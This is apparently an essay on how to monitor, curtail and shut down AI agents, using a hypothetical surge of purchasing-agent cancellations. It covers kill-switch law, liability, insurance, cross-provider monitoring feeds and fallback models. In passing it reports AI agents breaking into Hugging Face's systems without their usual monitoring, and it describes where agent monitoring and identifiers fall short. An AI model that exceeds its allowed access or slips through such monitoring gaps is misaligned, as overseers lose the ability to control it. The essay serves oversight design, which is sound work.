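Even if the trigger for a halt were published, somebody would still have the power to halt the agents of thousands of businesses at once. Some critics think nobody should have that power, however carefully a law defines it. They mostly accept rules, and they accept that agents will sometimes need stopping. But they want each firm to limit and stop its own agents, and they expect contracts, courts and insurers to handle what the firms miss.

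### Abuse, attack and delay

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the AI Kill Switch Act soon after its introduction, in an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He calls a mandated switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", especially when the technology carries speech. He thinks officials are very unlikely to use it in time against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a target, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety" when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

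The Fable 5 suspension lends some support to the fear of abuse. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting the decision in court, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new directive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused an earlier request from officials to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein found the legal authority for the directive plausible but the facts unclear. He wants Congress to set standards and a process, so his article supports limiting the power more than abolishing it.

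An attacker might also use the switch. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit that access. The comparison is loose, as the article admits, because the chip exposed secrets, while a kill switch could take a service offline. Providers can already switch off their own models, so the bill would add little for a hacker to exploit.

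An automatic pause looks easier to attack. Suppose a small supplier normally receives two cancellations an hour, and a rule pauses cancellations when they reach 20 times the normal rate. Forty sham cancellations in an hour would pause all the genuine ones too. A failing supplier might even arrange this itself to keep its customers.

Thierer is right about delay in a case like the purchasing agents, where the surge lasts 20 minutes. But the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 offline in an evening, and OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems over three days. Delay is a reason not to rely on officials deciding in the moment, but it is a weak objection to a pause set in advance.

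The false baseline argument, that firms neglect safety once they have met a required minimum, is harder to test. Reason's example is commercial drones, an industry China came to dominate while American companies waited for approvals. That suggests rules can hold back an industry, but not that they lead firms to neglect safety. OpenAI faced no kill-switch mandate in July, and it still ran its agents without its usual monitoring.

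### How certification could make agents more alike

Researchers who want more oversight of agents share some of the worry about power. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined identifiers for agents, live monitoring and activity logs. Banks and websites could enforce such measures by refusing agents that do not come from certified deployers. Chan and colleagues warn that people would then have to use those deployers' agents, even if the companies kept intrusive logs or the agents worked badly in their language. Relying on a few companies could also increase systemic risk.

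A balancing authority that certifies only a few models in order to manage surges may make them larger, because more agents will run on the same model. By a rough estimate based on the trading experiments of Ross and colleagues, cutting ten equally used models to three would raise the variance of the agents' average error by about a quarter, and cutting them to one would nearly double it.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar case about hacking, arguing that restricting access to AI models concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and that the money would be better spent on fixing vulnerable software faster. It cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by only six to nine months, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. This reasoning suits cyberattacks better than cancelled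 orders, because a company can patch its software, but a supplier can only prepare for losing its customers by keeping more cash.

### Limits that each deployer holds

Practitioners tend to start by defining what an agent may do. In IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues that an organisation should give each agent only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege, and use a kill switch only as a last resort. He also argues that directors and executives should approve a statement of which decisions the agent may make, up to what threshold, when it must refer a case upwards, and what only a person may decide.

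A company that deploys a purchasing agent might let it read contracts and cancel orders of up to $5,000, but not change a supplier's bank details. The company's purchasing software would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if the model made a mistake. The company also knows things no central body does, such as which of its orders can wait. If it sets a limit badly, the error affects one company.

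Random delays can help too. Britain's car chargers wait a random time before they start, and agents could do the same before they cancel. If each purchasing agent waits up to two hours and the supplier publishes a convincing denial at minute 30, the agents will have cancelled about 25,000 orders, worth $50 million, instead of 150,000. But if the report is true, the first buyers to cancel get the replacement goods, so each deployer gains by shortening its own delay. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which discusses how to divide power over AI, warns that spreading authority too widely can start this kind of race to the bottom. The British chargers' delay survives partly because regulations make it the default.

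Companies would more readily agree to stagger updates, because doing so protects them. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after it caused computers to crash in 2024. If a new version of the shared model introduced the tendency to drop suppliers, and only a tenth of that model's 270,000 agents had received it, those agents would cancel 13,500 orders instead of 135,000. Staging would not help if the older version had the same tendency.

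Dispersed controls work only if somebody uses them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, credits Hugging Face's own defences with stopping the July intrusion. But METR could not explain why many of the agents' runs ended, so it is hard to say how much those defences achieved. Perez also describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes and nobody pressed the stop button, although anyone could have. He wants a way to stop agents at every point where that is possible, and an emergency power over the infrastructure they run on.

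### What a mixture of models can do

The best argument for diversity is that it limits extreme losses. Suppose agents using one of five models would cancel half their orders after a false report, and agents using the other four would cancel none. If all 300,000 agents use the same model, there is a one-in-five chance that the supplier loses 150,000 orders. If the agents are spread evenly over the five models, it always loses 30,000. The average loss is the same, but many suppliers could survive losing $60 million of orders but not $300 million.

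*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests building diversity into economies of AI agents because agents seem to vary less than people do. In a simulated financial market, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that lowering the correlation between AI systems from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the model's risk multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. But it proposes a regulatory cap on correlation at important financial institutions, and some authority would have to measure the correlation and enforce the cap.

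Diversity is also hard to get by choosing a different provider. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Ross and colleagues report trading results that suggest the same, and add that each deployer will want the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with a mixture of models.

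The same problem weakens the popular safeguard of having a second model approve what the first proposes. Suppose each model would cancel half of the 300,000 orders after the false report. If their decisions were independent, they would agree on 75,000 cancellations. With a correlation of 0.6, they would agree on 120,000, so the check would save the supplier only 30,000 orders instead of 75,000.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many failures occurred in several versions. A model that judges others' work also tends to favour models that resemble it. Deployers may make this worse by choosing a small model as a cheap checker. Small models often learn from the output of large ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that they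 can inherit the large model's weaknesses.

### 1,500 careful deployers

Suppose all 1,500 deployers follow Popovski's advice. Each lets an agent cancel orders of up to $5,000 and requires a manager's approval once the company's cancellations pass $250,000 in an hour. After the news report, each company's agents cancel 100 orders of $2,000, for a total of $200,000. No company reaches its limit, so no manager is asked for approval, but the supplier has lost $300 million of orders.

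Chan and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure, noting that one agent moving resources quickly may be harmless but vast numbers doing so could overload a system. Better information might not change what a deployer does, because others bear most of the loss.

Suppose a deployer can find out within an hour whether the report is true. If it waits and the report is true, it pays $300 more per order for replacements. If it cancels immediately and the report is false, it spends $50 to reinstate the order, and the supplier loses $600 in profit. The table shows the deployer's expected cost per order, with and without liability for that lost profit.

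| Agent's belief that the report is true | Wait an hour | Cancel at once, no liability | Cancel at once, liable for $600 if the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $75 | $37.50 | $487.50 |
| 60% | $180 | $20 | $260 |
| 90% | $270 | $5 | $65 |

Without liability, cancelling at once is cheaper in every row, even when the agent thinks the report is probably false. With liability, waiting is cheaper in the first two rows, and no authority has to notice the surge or give an order. In the last row, the agent is so confident in the false report that it cancels even under full liability, and agents that share a model may all be equally confident.

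### Who would make the deployers pay

The law doesn't currently impose this liability. A buyer who uses a contractual right to cancel has done nothing wrong, and American courts rarely award damages for purely financial harm caused by carelessness. The supplier could instead write a cancellation fee into its contracts. A flat fee of $60 would make waiting cheaper in the first row of the table, but not in the second. Five hundred small suppliers could each add such a fee without knowing about the others, but a supplier may not risk it if a competitor charges nothing.

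Liability can also bring back Thierer's false baseline. Chan and colleagues suggest considering a deployer's compliance with voluntary standards when deciding how much the deployer owes. This would encourage companies to adopt the standards, but if compliance removed all liability, they would have little reason to do more than the standards require.

Insurance could turn liability into pressure on deployers before any harm occurs. If the report is false, each deployer owes $60,000, and an insurer that covers 500 of them owes $30 million for one afternoon. The insurer therefore has reason to ask which model each client uses and to charge more when too many use the same one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites research showing that cyber insurers already act as regulators in practice by turning disputed risks into conditions for cover.

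The price of insurance would depend heavily on how alike the agents were. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the capital needed to cover severe losses at a 99% safety level. The amount is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if that fleet shares a base model. An insurer that wrongly assumed independence would hold about a fifth of the capital it needed.

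*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurance will work for most risks from agents, but calls catastrophic risk from the most advanced agents "all but uninsurable" in ordinary private markets. The supplier's lost profit in the purchasing case, $90 million, is well below that level. For larger losses, governments might have to back the insurers, as the United States does for terrorism, and would then want a say in the rules.

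Platforms could also supply some of the incentive without commanding the agents. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents crowded onto the same carrier on the first day of every experiment. Limiting each carrier's capacity spread the excess shipments to other carriers within days, and telling agents how much capacity was left reduced concentration and doubled the shippers' surplus.

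The result may not apply to cancellations. An agent that learns a carrier is full will look elsewhere, but one that learns thousands of buyers have dropped a supplier may take this as proof that the report is true. A marketplace that published the number of cancellations could therefore cause many more, so holding them for an hour seems safer.

### What would support or weaken this view

Perez's figures support both sides. Two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible, those involving economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional means of ordering one, while those involving systems that act as agents mostly lacked a technical means. The purchasing agents fall into both groups. Deployers could build the technical means themselves, but they can't give anyone legal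 authority over other companies' agents.

The case against a central authority would be stronger if companies' own instructions and data made their agents respond differently to the same false report, even when the agents ran on the same model. It would also be stronger if local limits repeatedly ended surges, if insurers offered cover for correlated losses at prices that changed deployers' behavior, or if a court found that a government had ordered a shutdown in retaliation.

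The case against a central authority would be weaker if investigators found large surges in which every deployer had stayed within sensible limits, if companies removed random delays to get ahead of competitors, or if insurers excluded losses that hit many clients at once, leaving nobody to cover the joint risk. Finding out which of these is happening would require comparing agents across companies and providers, which a deployer that watches only its own agents can't do.

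## Whether anyone can see agents across many providers

Comparing agents across companies requires joining records that separate companies hold, within minutes if anyone is to act on the result. In the purchasing case, the provider knows which model its agents use and the marketplace knows which supplier they are dropping, but neither knows both. If someone could combine these facts by minute 2, a control room could act on them or they could trigger an automatic pause. Otherwise, the only controls worth having are those that need no shared data, such as each deployer's own limits.

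### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues set out three measures in 2024 that remain a good starting point. The first is the agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's actions so that certain recipients know an AI agent is involved. It might be a watermark on an image or a line of text in a request to a website. Its designers have to choose which actions carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies one particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. A regulator with complaints about a scam could match the identifier to its card and ask the company running the agent to investigate.

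Real-time monitoring software checks each action as it happens and flags problems. Because it has to do this immediately, it works best on clear rules, such as a spending cap. Chan and colleagues also suggest watching agents in groups and raising a flag when some indicator of their collective activity passes a threshold. For price-fixing, the indicator might be how closely the agents' prices move together.

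Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. After something goes wrong, investigators use them to trace the cause, and they may be able to follow a fault from one agent to another by combining logs from several companies.

| Measure | Agent on a hosted model | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The provider or cloud attaches it | The deployer attaches it, if it chooses to |
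| Real-time monitoring | The provider or cloud checks all model traffic, and platforms check what reaches them | Platforms check what reaches them, and a host sees only how hard its machines work |
| Activity logs | The provider or cloud keeps them, unless a contract forbids it, and platforms keep their part | The deployer and the platforms keep them |

The right-hand column is much weaker. Besides refusals by platforms, Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts ask customers with very large deployments to prove they have such measures. They also suggest making identifiers cheap and easy to get, following the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose free, automatic certificates helped make encrypted web connections normal.

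### What developers disclose

Few of these measures are visible from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Seven published the stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Six looked like human visitors because they sent strings like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, from home or local connections. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twelve products either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit.

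The researchers relied on public documents and emails with developers and ran no tests. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some developers probably monitor more than they advertise, and some products will have changed since. But an undocumented identifier adds little to a joint picture, because the supplier dealing with the agent can make little use of it. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that undisclosed agents make it harder for retailers, distributors and marketplaces to detect fraud or work out who is responsible for problems.

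Almost all the products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. That concentration is a reason to worry about agents acting alike, but it would also make them easier to monitor, because three developers and the clouds that serve their models could supply most of the model-side data. These companies would still lack context. HubSpot, for example, sells a service that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models, and Staufer and colleagues note that neither the platform nor the business fully sees what the other contributes.

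### Standards for agent identity

In the United States, much of the public work on identifiers is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. In January, CAISI asked for comments on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). Booth, Fisher and colleagues then proposed a project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) also asked for views on auditing and "non-repudiation", which means that nobody can later deny an action they took. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST launched a wider programme on 17 February.

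Progress since then has been slow. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a talk that one of its authors gave on 10 November. He described a planned project to demonstrate how to identify agents and check their permissions. A week later, the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it a potential project and was still collecting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that President Trump's order prescribes.)

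The project's purpose is also too narrow to provide a shared view of agents across providers. NIST wants to help organisations manage their own agents securely. That should give each company a better record of what its agents did, but it won't oblige the company to share it.

Industry groups are working on this too. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to one site with an account from another, told NIST that what companies have implemented for agent identity falls short of what people expect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proposed extension of that standard that would carry an agent's identity and the chain of delegation behind it. Tallam works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, so she has a commercial interest. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit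 Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. In the purchasing case, such logs would show whether buyers or their agents had decided to drop the supplier.

Monitoring is even less advanced. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, and NIST presents it as a catalogue of gaps, barriers and open questions.

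### Counting agents

There seems to be no published count of the agents running at any one time, and the figures people quote measure other things. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but a firm with one trial counts the same as a firm running 10,000 agents. Microsoft has promoted a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, from research it sponsored. METR did count agents in the Hugging Face case, estimating that roughly 1,200 communicated, but the investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to do so.

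Anyone taking a census would also have to decide what counts as one agent. An agent can start copies of itself to do parts of a job, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no methods for telling when this has happened. If each of the 300,000 purchasing agents briefly started three helpers, the population would be 1.2 million for a few minutes while the orders stayed the same, so counting actions is probably more useful than counting agents.

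### What a joint feed would contain

Each record in a joint monitoring feed would need at least five fields: the model version, the time, the type of action, its target and the amount. The provider or cloud has the model version. The deployer and the platform have the target and amount, and a provider can often find these in the text it processes, if its contract allows it to look. Each action would also need a reference number, because the provider, the deployer and the marketplace might all report the same action, such as a cancellation. The feed would also have to show whether the agent had only requested the action or the deployer's software had carried it out.

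A simple count would miss some of the worst cases. Suppose purchasing agents ordinarily place 150,000 orders every 20 minutes, spread over 10,000 suppliers, or 15 orders per supplier. One morning they all choose the same warehouse because it came top in a comparison they all read. The number of orders, the type of action and the average amount are unchanged, so only the target field would show that the warehouse's share of orders has risen from 0.01% to 100%, which is more than it can fill.

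Knowing the target is sometimes not enough either. If the bad news concerns 500 small suppliers, each loses only 15 orders a minute, and someone has to group the suppliers by industry to see all 7,500 cancellations. With hiring agents, the common factor might be the ethnicity or age of the people they reject, and a feed of this kind should probably never hold that information.

Similar behaviour among agents does not prove that anything is wrong. Thousands of agents may renew software licences on the first of the month without causing a problem. A grid operator can subtract a schedule to get area control error, but a feed would need a substitute for that schedule, such as each supplier's recent rate of cancellations.

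### The first 20 minutes

The table assumes, as before, that the supplier takes half its orders through one marketplace and that the two clouds carry equal shares of the traffic. The rows overlap because one cancellation passes through several parties.

| Party | Cancellations by minute 20 | What it can tell | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 90,000 | The model version, and a rise in traffic of under 4% | Whether the cancellations went through, and what happens on other routes |
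| Each of two clouds | 22,500 | The model version, and a small rise in traffic | The same as the provider |
| Hosts of rented machines, together | 10,000 | About 42 more busy chips | The model, the action and the supplier |
| Each deployer | 100 | The supplier, the amount and the agent's stated reasons | That 1,499 others are doing the same |
| Marketplace | 75,000 | The supplier, the amount and the time | Which model is involved, and what happens off its site |
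| Supplier | 150,000 | Its total loss of orders | That one model accounts for most of it |
| A feed that joins them all | 150,000 | One supplier, with 135,000 cancellations from one model | Whether the news report is true |

If the supplier normally loses one order a minute, the surge passes 20 times the normal rate in less than a second. The delay then depends almost entirely on how often companies report. If they report every minute, an alarm could sound at minute 1, leaving a minute for checks before a pause at minute 2.

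The feed wouldn't need everybody to take part. The provider and the two clouds alone would report 6,750 cancellations in the first minute. A random 1% of all records would include about 75 cancellations from that minute, compared with one every 100 minutes in normal times. But a 1% sample would miss a small firm losing its only 30 customers.

The arithmetic is easy, but getting companies to send the data and describe the same action in the same way is harder. Twenty of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. It standardises the messages but lets each toolmaker choose its own names, so one firm's "cancel_order" may be another's "close_po". An agreed list of labels for important actions would help a great deal, and wouldn't require anyone to share data first.

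The supplier's row also weakens the case for a feed, because the supplier can already see all 150,000 cancellations, and a phone number to call might do nearly as much good as a new data system. A feed adds the most when the damage is spread across hundreds of victims.

### Seconds and days

Governments are getting information about AI incidents on a different timescale altogether.

| Channel | Longest delay | Status |
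|---|---|---|
| Balancing authority's readings | 6 seconds | Binding |
| Alert inside a European algorithmic trading firm | 5 seconds | Binding |
| FRONTIER Act incident report | 72 hours | Proposed |
| California incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Binding |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
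| AI Kill Switch Act incident report | 15 days | Proposed |

Even within the 24-hour deadline, 72 surges like this one could occur one after another. The deadlines also tend to start only once a company knows of an incident, and in the purchasing case the provider might never know. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes from the European Union's AI Act that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to oversee agents effectively or intervene in what they do.

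### The danger of one store of everyone's activity

A faster channel would carry far more sensitive information. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over people's tasks, information about the agents becomes information about the people. It may also be easier to collect than information about human activity, because agent traffic passes through a few companies. A government could use the channel to track a political group's spending, and an attacker who broke into it would get all the information at once.

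Businesses also have reason to object, because a record of which suppliers a firm uses and how much it pays them would reveal many of its trade secrets. A trader with early access to such records could sell a supplier's shares before anyone else knew that buyers were leaving.

American financial regulators have tried to build something similar. Investigators took nearly five months to reconstruct the flash crash of May 2010, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks every order in American shares and options from start to finish. The SEC first proposed real-time reporting, but after complaints about cost it settled for 8 a.m. the next trading day. The system took most of a decade to build. Critics attacked it as mass surveillance of investors, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring individuals' names, addresses and birth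 years. The SEC had legal power over every firm involved, yet the record still arrives too late for use in an emergency. A feed for purchasing agents would have to cover companies that no one supervises.

Chan and colleagues would limit both the detail in the records and the number of records that anyone can see. An official might routinely get totals, but get a named company's records only after an independent adjudicator approved the request. Removing names may not protect people well enough. Tallam cites an experiment in which AI agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to specific people by dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless.

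### Totals without individual records

Cryptographers have a better way to compute simple totals, called secret sharing. Each company splits its count into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two separately managed servers. Neither server can recover the count from the number it receives. Each server adds up the numbers from all the companies, and the two sums add up to the total. In the example below, all arithmetic wraps round at one million, like a car's mileage counter.

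| Company | True count in minute 1 | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 4,500 | 812,004 | 192,496 |
| First cloud | 1,125 | 390,118 | 611,007 |
| Second cloud | 1,125 | 57,645 | 943,480 |
| Sum, after wrapping | 6,750 | 259,767 | 746,983 |

Server A's sum plus server B's is 1,006,750, which wraps round to 6,750. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published a practical system of this kind, Prio, in 2017, with a check that stops a participant from submitting an absurd number. Apple and Google used it during the pandemic to collect statistics from their Covid exposure apps, and the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt ran one of the servers. The method therefore works at scale, but it fails if the two servers' operators secretly pool their data. It also needs a separate total for every supplier, which means keeping many totals.

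A total can still give someone away, for instance when only one deployer buys from a certain supplier. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a remedy, which means adding random noise to the published number. The formal promise is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in whether one deployer is included, M is the procedure that publishes the noisy total, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that deployer. At ε = 0.1, including the deployer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11.

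If the system counts at most ten cancellations per deployer per minute, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141. That noise barely affects a total of 7,500, but it hides the 15 cancellations at one small supplier. An analyst would therefore have to publish industry totals to find the 500-supplier surge.

The protection also weakens with each total released. In the simplest calculation, the ε values add up, so releasing a total every minute for a day brings ε to 144, which gives no practical protection. A better design would report only when a total passed a threshold, because known methods can then limit most of the privacy loss to the alarms. The alarm should probably go to whoever operates the pause and not to the public, because a public alarm could set off more cancellations.

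### A trial that would settle the question

The provider, the two clouds, the marketplace and a few hundred volunteer deployers could test all this with dummy suppliers and orders that ship nothing. Over several months, an outside team would stage 40 events at times the operators don't know. In ten of them, agents acting alike would harm one large supplier, and in another ten they would harm hundreds of small ones. The other 20 would be busy but harmless, such as month-end renewals. A second team would try to extract a single deployer's orders from whatever the system published.

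The participants should set the pass marks beforehand. For example, the system might pass if it raises an alarm within two minutes in at least 18 of the 20 harmful events and in no more than two of the harmless ones. With so few events, even catching all 20 harmful ones would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system catches more than about 86% of such surges.

The most informative comparison would be between the joint feed and the marketplace alone. If the marketplace gave warning just as early in every case, nobody would need to pool data. If only the joint feed caught the surges spread over many small suppliers, a central body could do something no one else could. If the second team recovered even one company's orders, or the volunteers began leaving their agents unlabelled to avoid the feed, the critics of central authority would have the stronger argument, at least until someone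 built a safer system.

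## What could serve as reserves, and whether agents can be stopped selectively

Suppose the joint feed works, and by minute 2 an authority knows that agents on one model are dropping a supplier because of a false report. The authority could order the whole model withdrawn, but that would also stop the model's other work, which may include answering bank customers, sorting messages for clinics and writing software. Whether it has a better option depends on what could take over the work and how narrowly anyone can stop the agents doing the harm.

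### What would count as a reserve

On the grid, a megawatt from a reserve generator does the same job as the megawatt it replaces. AI services have nothing so interchangeable.

| Possible reserve | What it replaces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | The withdrawn model's decisions | It may have the same fault, or too little room |
| Spare computing capacity | The machines that a surge or a fallback needs | It can't correct a faulty model |
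| Staff | Human judgement on the tasks that matter most | There are too few people, and they may be out of practice |
| Delay | Nothing, but it gives the other reserves time to start | Some tasks can't wait |

A fallback model is the model a provider or deployer moves work to after withdrawing another. The easiest choice is an earlier version of the same model, because the deployers' instructions and tools already fit it. This works well when the withdrawn version introduced the fault, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

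However, versions from the same family share much of their training data and methods, so an older fault is probably present in both. Suppose the provider stops its service at minute 5, with 67,500 cancellations still to come, and moves the agents to the previous version. If that version also decides to cancel in 60% of cases, 40,500 of the cancellations still go ahead.

A rival's model is probably a better fallback, though perhaps not by much, because different companies' models were so alike in the trading experiments of Ross and colleagues. The safest course is to test the fallback on the input that caused the trouble before moving everyone to it. This test might take only minutes if the provider has the input and the agents' instructions.

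Leaving spare computing capacity idle is expensive, but AI providers have begun to sell a cheaper service that they may interrupt, as power companies do. According to Google's *Priority inference*, Flex requests to its Gemini models cost half the standard price and are "sheddable", meaning that Google may drop them when it is busy. Google aims to answer them within 1 to 15 minutes. Such traffic is probably the closest thing AI services have to an operating reserve, because a provider could drop it in an emergency and run the fallback on the same machines.

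Paying for priority is different from reserving capacity. Databricks, which sells access to models through its data platform, states that its priority mode reserves no capacity. In *Priority Tier*, Mistral tells customers to arrange any capacity increase ahead of time.

Staff can take over only a small part of the work. If a person needs ten minutes for a task, replacing agents that do 6,000 tasks an hour takes 1,000 people. They also have to remember how to do the job. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and found gaps in their working practices. A company could instead keep conventional software ready to handle routine orders without a model, such as a program that reorders stock when it falls to a fixed level.

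### Room for 250,000 tasks out of 600,000

In an illustrative case, a provider withdraws a model that handles 600,000 tasks an hour, and the fallback can take on only 250,000 of them. Each hour, the other 350,000 tasks must wait or go undone.

Delaying tasks does little harm only if the service can catch up later. After three hours, the backlog is 1.05 million tasks. If the original model then returns with 10% more capacity than it normally needs, it can clear 60,000 waiting tasks an hour and finish the backlog in 17.5 hours. Keeping the fallback running alongside it would cut that to under three and a half hours.

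Even the 250,000 may be too high, because OpenAI limits how quickly traffic may grow in its premium Fast mode and advises customers who change models to shift traffic gradually, over hours. If traffic to the fallback had to rise evenly from zero over two hours, the fallback would complete 250,000 tasks in that time instead of 500,000.

Demand can also jump during an emergency. An engineer's account on DZone describes a company that used a language model to summarise repair tickets for its network. When a storm cut power to more than a million homes and businesses, the tickets rose to about six times their usual number, and the amount of text going through the model rose even faster. This is only one account, but the pattern is plausible. If the 600,000 tasks include 40,000 urgent ones, a sixfold rise would bring those to 240,000 and nearly fill the fallback.

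Someone must therefore rank the tasks in advance, as grid operators rank circuits for load shedding. The table compares a ranking by need with a ranking by price, under the assumption that the customers who pay for priority exactly fill the fallback capacity.

| Type of task | Tasks an hour | Done if ranked by need | Done if ranked by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic messages, stolen cards and other urgent reports | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
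| Live customer service | 160,000 | 160,000 | 90,000 |
| Purchasing | 150,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Writing code | 130,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Marketing reports | 120,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

Ranking by price leaves 30,000 urgent tasks waiting while 20,000 marketing reports run. The table makes both rankings look better than they are because it treats all tasks as equal in size. One coding task can use as much computing as a hundred short messages, so a real ranking would have to count computing time.

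### Who has ranked the tasks

Providers rank their traffic, and their published rankings are based on payment. Google charges 75–100% more than the standard price for Priority requests. It says it will not shed these requests, but it moves them to standard service when they exceed their limits. Anthropic puts Priority Tier requests ahead of all others. Cohere (2026), which sells models to businesses, serves higher-paid tiers first and rejects a request early if its queue is already too long to meet the promised time.

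Price gives some indication of which agents most need to keep running. A bank that would lose money while its fraud checks were down will usually pay for priority, and a marketing department usually won't. But a small clinic may not have the budget, or may never have considered it, and the people who send it messages have no say in the decision. These tiers were also designed for busy periods, when the provider still has most of its capacity.

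Ranking by use is easier inside one company. *The Internal Capacity Market* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, suggests that a firm guarantee capacity for services that people are waiting on, let routine production work borrow that capacity when it is idle, and hold software tests to a fixed limit. Any firm could adopt such a ranking now, but it wouldn't help a provider choose between one firm's customers and another's.

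The law doesn't supply the missing list either. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found none that sets the order in which a stop should proceed. He would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triage or payment approval, which he says no existing law does. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would only require Homeland Security to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies could act sooner through contracts. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* suggests that chief information officers consider intervention controls in their agreements with vendors before any law requires them.

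American telephone rules show that public authorities can rank private traffic. CISA runs a programme in which hospitals, emergency call centres and similar bodies can register their lines at one of five priority levels, and telephone companies must install or repair those lines before others. An AI version could let a clinic register its message-sorting agent once, at no charge, and require every provider to honour the registration.

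Such lists go wrong when they leave out something that essential users depend on. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators cut power to gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, which left power stations even shorter of fuel. The same mistake with AI agents would be to cut off the coding agents that engineers were using to repair the withdrawn model.

### From slower rates to shutdown

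Curtailment need not go as far as withdrawal. The measures below run from the mildest to the strongest.

| Measure | Who can apply it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rates | Providers, clouds and platforms | Live conversations and anything with a deadline |
| Random delays | Deployers, or platforms for the requests they receive | Tasks that must happen in a set order, and purchases where the first buyer gets the goods |
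| Loss of one tool | The deployer or the tool's owner, and the provider if it runs the tool | Every task that needs the tool, including harmless ones |
| Read-only mode | Deployers and platforms, by withdrawing permission to change anything | Every task that has to end in an action |
| Suspension of an account | Providers, clouds and platforms | All of one customer's work, including tasks in progress |
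| Shutdown of a model | Providers and clouds, and hosts that switch off rented machines | Everyone's work on that model |

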